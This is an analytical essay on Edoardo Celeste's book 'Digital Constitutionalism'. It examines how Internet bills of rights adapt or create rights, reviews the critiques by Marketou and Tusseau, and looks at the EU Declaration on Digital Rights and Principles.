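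The traditional right to equality is clearly linked to language and disability, but its link to net neutrality is looser. It protects people from worse treatment because of who they are, while net neutrality protects data. An operator that slowed one company's videos for every customer would break net neutrality without treating any customer worse than another. Celeste argues that people now need the Internet to exercise their other rights, so interference with traffic threatens equal enjoyment of those rights. This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on a claim about the Internet's importance as well as on equality.

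The adaptation of privacy is more convincing. Celeste identifies three rules that drafters drew from it:

- **No mass surveillance.** The African Declaration says that "mass surveillance shall be prohibited by law", and permits targeted surveillance only on reasonable suspicion of serious crime and with a judge's approval.
- **Anonymity.** The Italian Declaration protects people who communicate anonymously, but a court may order their identification, for example when they have violated someone's dignity or fundamental rights.
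- **Encryption.** The Open Internet Policy Principles of 1997 give users "any form of cryptographic technology they choose" and reject schemes that would guarantee the police a key in advance.

In each case the purpose of the older right is still recognisable. A state that had to open letters by hand could watch only a limited number of people, so a rule against watching everyone was less necessary. Digital tools removed that practical limit, and the drafters proposed replacing it with a legal one.

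### Rights that Celeste calls new

Celeste calls a right "new" when it has become independent of the right it grew out of and now produces further rights.

Data protection is his main example. In some charters, including those of UNESCO and the African coalition, it remains part of privacy. In others it stands alone and covers any data about a person, private or not. The Italian Declaration protects such data to secure people's dignity and identity as well as their privacy. Some drafters added a right to own one's data, and the Nigerian bill would have let heirs inherit it. Under the German working group's charter for the European Union, only humans may make decisions about life and death, physical integrity and the loss of liberty.

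Celeste places the right to Internet access at the centre of the system because people increasingly need access to exercise their other rights. His footnote names nine of the 26 charters that list this right first. Drafters wanted access to be affordable and free of discrimination, and many added education in how to use the technology. The Delhi Declaration also protects people who choose to stay offline, stating that Internet use "should not become a requirement for access to public services".

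Celeste uses "e-democracy" for a group of claims that people should be able to obtain official information electronically, take part in public decisions and use public services online. The Open Internet Policy Principles included a right to public information "without any showing of need or intended use". Some later charters also require governments to publish their data without waiting for a request.

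Celeste then combines many clauses into a "right to a digital forum", a right to an Internet that serves the public and follows democratic principles. The phrase "digital public forum" comes from a charter by an Italian group, the Social Innovation Society. The Delhi Declaration supports the idea most strongly, since its authors wanted email, web search and social networking to be public goods. But the wider right is Celeste's own synthesis, and the narrow set also contains texts whose authors wanted much less, such as the Commission's summary of consumer protections.

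The label "new" fits some of these rights better than others. The EU's Charter made data protection a separate right from privacy in 2000, before all but two of the 26 texts appeared. Celeste cites two declarations for the "right to be forgotten", which lets people have search engines remove certain results about them. Both the Italian declaration (2015) and the German working group's (2016) came after the European Court of Justice recognised the right in 2014. He also traces the limits on automated decisions to European data protection law. In these cases the ideas apparently passed from the law into the declarations, but his theory of stimulation also requires ideas to pass from the declarations into the law.

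### How much agreement there is

One test of a proposed right is whether it recurs across regions and types of author. Celeste's footnotes allow rough estimates of how often each right appears, though he gives no counts himself. These estimates are minimums because the lists in the footnotes may be incomplete.

Encryption does well on this test. Celeste cites eight charters for it, dating from 1997 to 2016 and written by campaigners, a Philippine legislator, an African coalition and the Council of Europe, among others. For applying due process to private companies, he cites only the Internet Governance Forum charter and a Council of Europe recommendation, though the African Declaration's clause on appeals would make a third. Two or three documents are thin support for one of the book's main examples. This may be partly because the narrow set ends in 2016, and the Santa Clara Principles appeared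 in 2018.

No technology company issued any of the 26 texts in the narrow set, though company representatives took part in drafting a few of them. The set is therefore not evidence that companies and their critics ask for the same rights.

The texts are also not fully independent, because their drafters borrowed from older documents, sometimes the same one. NETmundial's participants copied an article of the Universal Declaration, and the preamble of the Internet Governance Forum charter also echoes it. The German group paraphrased the EU Charter's provision on human dignity. Celeste takes this borrowing as a sign that the drafters are continuing existing human rights law, but it also means that simple totals may overstate how much the texts agree.

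In a later project, the Digital Constitutionalism Network, a group of academics formed in late 2019, maintains an updated version of the wide set. Its researchers record whether each document contains each of a long list of rights and principles, with page numbers so that others can check the coding. They also note whether the document focuses on artificial intelligence. These records would make it easier to count how often a right appears and to find out when it first appeared and who proposed it.

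Even complete counts would not show whether a declaration changed the law. A researcher would have to trace a clause through drafts and debates into a statute, a judgment or a company's rules. Celeste leaves how far the declarations have influenced other norms to future research.

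## What reviewers and later authors made of the book

The most detailed published discussion of the book began as a round table at a conference near Paris in November 2023. The speakers were Celeste and two public lawyers, Afroditi Marketou of the University of Paris-Est Créteil and Guillaume Tusseau of Sciences Po. In 2025 the *Revue des droits et libertés fondamentaux*, a French law journal, published their texts as *Autour de l'ouvrage d'Edoardo Celeste, « Digital Constitutionalism »*. This appears to be the only full review of the book. Celeste contributed a summary but no reply, so the best answers to the two critics are those already in the book.

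Both critics admire the book. Marketou thinks lawyers too often let engineers define legal problems, for example by treating a biased algorithm as one that only needs better training data, and she welcomes a book that insists on constitutional values. Her doubts are more about applying constitutional ideas to digital technology at all than about Celeste's reasoning. Tusseau admits he put his points more bluntly than rigour would require, in order to start a discussion.

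### Whether individual rights fit the problem

Marketou argues that many of the rights in the declarations are closer to collective liberties than individual rights. In the theory of global constitutionalism that Celeste often draws on, a right belongs to a person, who decides whether to use it, and its protection depends on the facts of each case. The "civil liberties" of the common law and the French *libertés publiques* were more like general conditions of a free political order. She places data protection in this older tradition, along with free expression, private correspondence and association. If a company profiles a whole population, for instance, one user who withdraws consent changes little for everyone else.

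Profiling also makes it harder to say who holds the right. A profile combines fragments of data from many people to predict how someone of a certain type will behave, and the resulting groups may not match any that people would recognise. Someone who loses out because of a profile may not know who else is in the same position, or what kind of discrimination to allege. Marketou therefore asks who could invoke the rights in the declarations.

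Celeste's "right to a digital forum" is a partial answer. He describes it as both a right of all individuals and an obligation of every dominant actor to keep the Internet open, stable and decentralised. That obligation would exist even if nobody complained, so the book already includes something like a collective liberty, though Celeste calls it a right. The label still matters for enforcement, because a person can sue over their own right, while a collective liberty usually needs a regulator or an association to defend it. In his conclusion, Celeste calls for shared governance and "mechanisms of review", but he names no body that could bring a case.

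### Procedure and the separation of powers

Marketou also thinks Celeste relies heavily on procedure: transparency, openness, wide participation and review. She cites a 2023 article in which Monika Zalnieriute attacked "procedural fetishism". Marketou would rather call much of this work "digital administrativism", since it adjusts how institutions exercise power without giving people a way to contest the substance. She finds the same weakness in European Union regulation, especially on surveillance, policing, borders and asylum.

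This criticism fits some parts of the book better than others. A ban on mass surveillance and a right to encryption both limit what a state may do, however carefully its officials follow procedure. Due process on platforms is more vulnerable to the criticism, because a fair appeal can still end with a bad rule being faithfully applied. Marketou also has doubts about e-democracy and the digital forum, which assume that well-informed citizens can reach legitimate decisions if their institutions work properly. She thinks digital technology has made it harder for people even to agree on what counts as objective information. Celeste's case for open participation depends on that assumption, and more participation would not by itself make it true.

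Tusseau finds a different gap, saying that the book deals mainly with rights and less with the separation of powers, although article 16 of the French Declaration requires both. On a platform, one company writes the terms of use, enforces them and settles disputes about them, often by algorithm. He regards this as a new form of the despotism that late eighteenth-century constitutionalists wanted to prevent.

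Stronger rights might even make the problem worse. A right to an effective remedy makes whoever hears appeals more important, and on Meta's platforms that can be the Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its content decisions. Both critics object that such a body depends too much on the company whose power it is supposed to limit.

Celeste recognises the concentration of power and writes that no single sector of society should regulate the digital forum alone. But he says little about how to divide the powers of an actual company, so Tusseau's objection stands, although Tusseau thinks few writers in the field deal with both halves of article 16 together.

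His other complaint about scope is weaker. He distinguishes a "thin" digital constitutionalism, which applies existing rights online, from a "thick" one, which adds new rights such as disconnection from work or human intervention in automated decisions. He associates Celeste with the thick version and says that scholars rarely explore how the two fit together. Yet Celeste covers both when he sorts rights by whether drafters repeated them, adapted them or developed them into new ones. Celeste does not, however, compare how well the old and new rights protect people in practice.

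### Whether ordinary law does more

Marketou's most serious objection is that the people who make decisions about the Internet do not take the declarations into account. She also thinks Celeste blurs his distinction between constitutional ideas and the process of constitutionalisation when he turns to the declarations, because he treats the use of constitutional language as already part of constitutional change. If anyone who adopts the language contributes to the process, scholars lose a means of criticising people who use it without accepting any limits. She wonders whether, on this reasoning, the best constitution for the Internet would be one that bound nobody.

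Celeste argues in the book that declarations work slowly, by stimulating other institutions, and do not need to be binding themselves. He doesn't say how long this should take, so a lack of results so far cannot refute him. Marketou states that decision-makers ignore the declarations, but she offers no study of what decision-makers read.

Marketou thinks that more concrete legal tools restrain companies better. Her examples from EU law are the "employment relationship" in the directive on platform workers, "unfair practices" in the Digital Markets Act, and "diligence" in the Digital Services Act. She argues that technology companies built their power with contracts, trade secrets, patents and immunity from liability for what users post, so lawyers should reinterpret or rebuild those tools.

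She makes a similar point about the state. When French public services move online and shut some people out, she thinks an ordinary urgent procedure before the administrative courts can help more than the special procedure for fundamental freedoms. The Delhi Declaration states a principle meant to protect people who stay offline, while the ordinary French procedure gives them access to a judge who can issue orders.

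Celeste could accept all these examples. He counts ordinary statutes as constitutional counteractions, calls the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) a "perfect example", and writes that new principles in national constitutions are no longer enough. Both authors also expect the law to develop gradually. They disagree about whether the declarations add anything to the statutes. A successful statute supports Celeste's broad account of counteractions, but it does not show that a declaration contributed to it.

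### When constitutional ideas help the companies

Tusseau asks whether constitutionalism caused part of the problem it is now supposed to solve. In the United States, the First Amendment bars the state from censoring speech, and a statute, Section 230, largely shields online services from liability for users' posts. Courts read these rules in a way that left companies free to govern the spaces where people talk. Tusseau sees the same difficulty in the French Constitutional Council's 2020 decision on a law against hateful content online. By protecting speech from the state, judges may leave it more exposed to companies, which pursue profit, are unelected and use technology that is hard for outsiders to inspect.

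The book contains part of an answer to Tusseau's argument. Celeste acknowledges that American constitutional guarantees do not reach private companies, and he values the declarations because their drafters address companies directly. Addressing companies directly avoids the difficulty only while the text remains a declaration. If a legislature turned it into law, the legislature would again be regulating what companies publish, and the companies could object on free speech grounds. Tusseau's argument therefore applies at the point where stimulation is supposed to take effect. The obstacle varies between legal systems, though, as the EU's rules on platforms show.

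Tusseau also worries about the word "constitution". A constitution limits power, but also organises it and makes it harder to challenge. Since people associate the word with liberty, anyone who opposes a "constitutional" arrangement starts at a disadvantage. He cites Luz Helena Orozco, who warned in 2023 that digital constitutionalism could become a marketing strategy for private powers, and Róisín Costello, who that same year called it a possible "faux ami", or false friend.

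Celeste had considered this danger in his discussion of Facebook's "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities". The company promised users notice of changes and a chance to comment on them, and in 2009 it announced that they could vote on amendments to the terms. Celeste thinks Facebook dropped the title in 2018 because the GDPR required companies to inform users in clear and plain language, and the solemn name could mislead them. If he is right, an ordinary regulation ended the constitutional pretence, which supports Marketou's view more than the theory that constitutional language helps to restrain companies.

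Tusseau draws his most pessimistic point from an 1862 lecture by the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle. Lassalle thought that people appeal to a constitution when its norms no longer match the real distribution of power, by which time they have already lost. Celeste starts from much the same mismatch, which he calls constitutional anaemia, but he believes that lawmakers can still cure it. Both would expect people to write more declarations as the mismatch grows, so the number of declarations does not show which of them is right. Without committing himself to Lassalle's view, Tusseau uses it to suggest that scholars should look for forms of political order other than constitutionalism, but he does not say what these might be.

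### Critics of the wider field

Other authors have criticised digital constitutionalism without reviewing this book. According to Yilma's *Reimagining Digital Constitutionalism* (2025), their main complaint is that scholars apply the old term "constitutionalism" to mere regulation and self-regulation, which do not meet its minimum standards. Petros Terzis opposed digital constitutionalism in a 2024 article, "Against Digital Constitutionalism".

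Some of these critics engage with Celeste more directly than others. Golia's *Critique of Digital Constitutionalism* (2023) lists the book in a footnote among recent contributions. In *Constitucionalismo digital*, Pereira and Keller (2022) quote his 2019 article, which defines digital constitutionalism as an "ideology". They place this definition at one end of a range of uses, with mere descriptions of new norms at the other, and call the concept imprecise in their subtitle. Marketou disagrees and considers the definition an important contribution, because it lets lawyers study what campaigners, users and companies say about rights as well as what states enact.

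The complaint about regulation applies to Celeste's broad category of counteractions, which includes Facebook's terms and the rulings of domain-name arbitrators. It is less damaging to his account of the declarations, because he openly says that they have no constitutional force, and a charter drafted on Reddit is clearly not a regulation. The warnings about corporate marketing also apply to only part of the book, since no technology company issued any of the 26 texts in his narrow set.

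Celeste defends the concept in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism: A Counter-Critique*, where he sorts the critics' arguments into three types and ends with his reply. He presented an earlier version in March 2023, eight months before the round table, so the paper did not begin as an answer to Marketou and Tusseau.

The chapter also partly supports the complaint about imprecision. Celeste writes that the scholars who used the term between 2009 and 2018 did not define it, and that its later spread to courts, policymakers and companies has not made it clearer. He asked ChatGPT, which gave a definition and ten "key elements", but when he rephrased the question, it answered that no standard definition existed.

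### Who has used the book since

Later work has most clearly continued the book's collection of texts. In June 2025 the Digital Constitutionalism Network launched the second version of its database, which holds more than 300 documents from 1992 to 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #80 Launch of the Digital Constitutionalism Database v2* (2025). In early 2026 the network reported that the database was a finalist for a university collaboration award.

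The database adds later texts to the book's 199, but the researchers must have left out or redated at least one, because Celeste's earliest document dates from 1986, six years before the database begins. They also include documents by companies, which could help to test whether companies and campaigners ask for the same rights.

The Network took over Celeste's texts but not his definition of digital constitutionalism. ZeMKI, the research centre at the University of Bremen that hosts the database project, describes digital constitutionalism as the political process of entrenching rights and principles in the governance of digital technology. This is closer to what Celeste calls constitutionalisation. It is also easier to study, because researchers can observe who proposed a principle and what became of it, and they can use the definition without accepting his thesis that the lack of legal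 force is an advantage.

Yilma, who had earlier objected to "rights inflation", discloses in a 2025 article that he is a founding member of the Network. He has therefore joined the effort to collect and study the declarations, though he did not start from Celeste's view of their value.

In September 2024 Celeste, Clara Iglesias Keller and Dennis Redeker published a chapter, "Digital Bills of Rights", in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Constitutionalism*, as announced in the Digital Constitutionalism Network's *New Chapter on Digital Bills of Rights*. Like the book, it covers Internet bills of rights and discusses their borrowed language and structure. The change from "Internet" to "digital" in the name is sensible, given how unsettled Celeste found the drafters' vocabulary. Keller co-wrote the chapter two years after criticising the concept of digital constitutionalism.

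These uses show that the book belongs to an active research programme, but they are weak evidence of wider acceptance because Celeste, Keller, Redeker and Yilma are all members of the Network. Marketou and Tusseau, who are outside this group, are interested in the definition and the subject but less persuaded by the thesis.

### The European Union's declaration

The strongest support for the book's thesis would be a case in which the declarations influenced a lawmaker. The best candidate is the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles for the Digital Decade, which the European Commission had only announced when Celeste was writing. The Commission, the European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 15 December 2022, two months after the book came out. It has 24 articles and 51 political commitments, and its preamble states that it is only declaratory.

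Celeste (2025), in *Digital Constitutionalism, EU Digital Sovereignty Ambitions*, describes how the EU institutions wrote the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles. The Commission announced the plan in March 2021, then held a public consultation, a survey and workshops with groups such as trade unions, children and elderly people. Its research service also analysed thirty digital rights declarations published between 2014 and 2021 by bodies ranging from international organisations to local communities.

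That analysis is direct evidence against Marketou's claim that decision-makers ignore the declarations, because officials studied thirty of them before the three institutions agreed on a text. It does not show that the officials adopted anything they read. A researcher could check by comparing the draft the Commission published in January 2022 with the thirty texts, looking for wording or principles that came from them and not from EU law.

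Much of the content did come from EU law. Celeste finds that only five principles are worded as rights, and that these restate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He sees a real development in just one, a right not to face unlawful online surveillance, pervasive tracking or interception, which he traces to judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. So at least on these points, the ideas passed from binding law into a declaration, while stimulation requires the opposite.

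The Commission's draft addressed EU citizens, and the Council extended it to "all people living in the EU". Drafters of earlier declarations had also preferred to grant rights to everyone, but Celeste does not trace the Council's wording to an earlier charter. The Council also added references to fundamental rights and ethical standards in the use of artificial intelligence. Celeste attributes the Council's changes to criticism from the people and groups consulted on the draft.

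The EU text also fits rather poorly with the book's explanation of why declarations exist. Celeste had argued that they give outsiders the freedom to experiment while official institutions move slowly, but the EU text came from three institutions that have the power to make law and chose a non-binding form. Celeste now describes its purpose as "programmatic and educative", meaning that it sets goals for future policy and spreads the EU's approach at home and abroad, including through trade relations. Promoting one region's text might also worry Azzariti, who feared that a single charter for the world could become a form of "cultural colonialism".

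Celeste cites Hoepman's criticism that the EU declaration is fundamentally liberal because it gives people agency instead of protecting them. This resembles Marketou's objection that constitutional rights assume a free and rational individual. The objection may apply more strongly to the EU declaration than to a campaign group's charter, since the institutions behind the declaration could have imposed duties on companies instead.

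They were already doing so. The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act in September and October 2022, before the declaration, so the finished declaration could influence only later measures. The Commission acknowledged that some of the declaration's principles "may require further action", and it planned yearly reports, opinion surveys and recommendations to member states to track progress on them.
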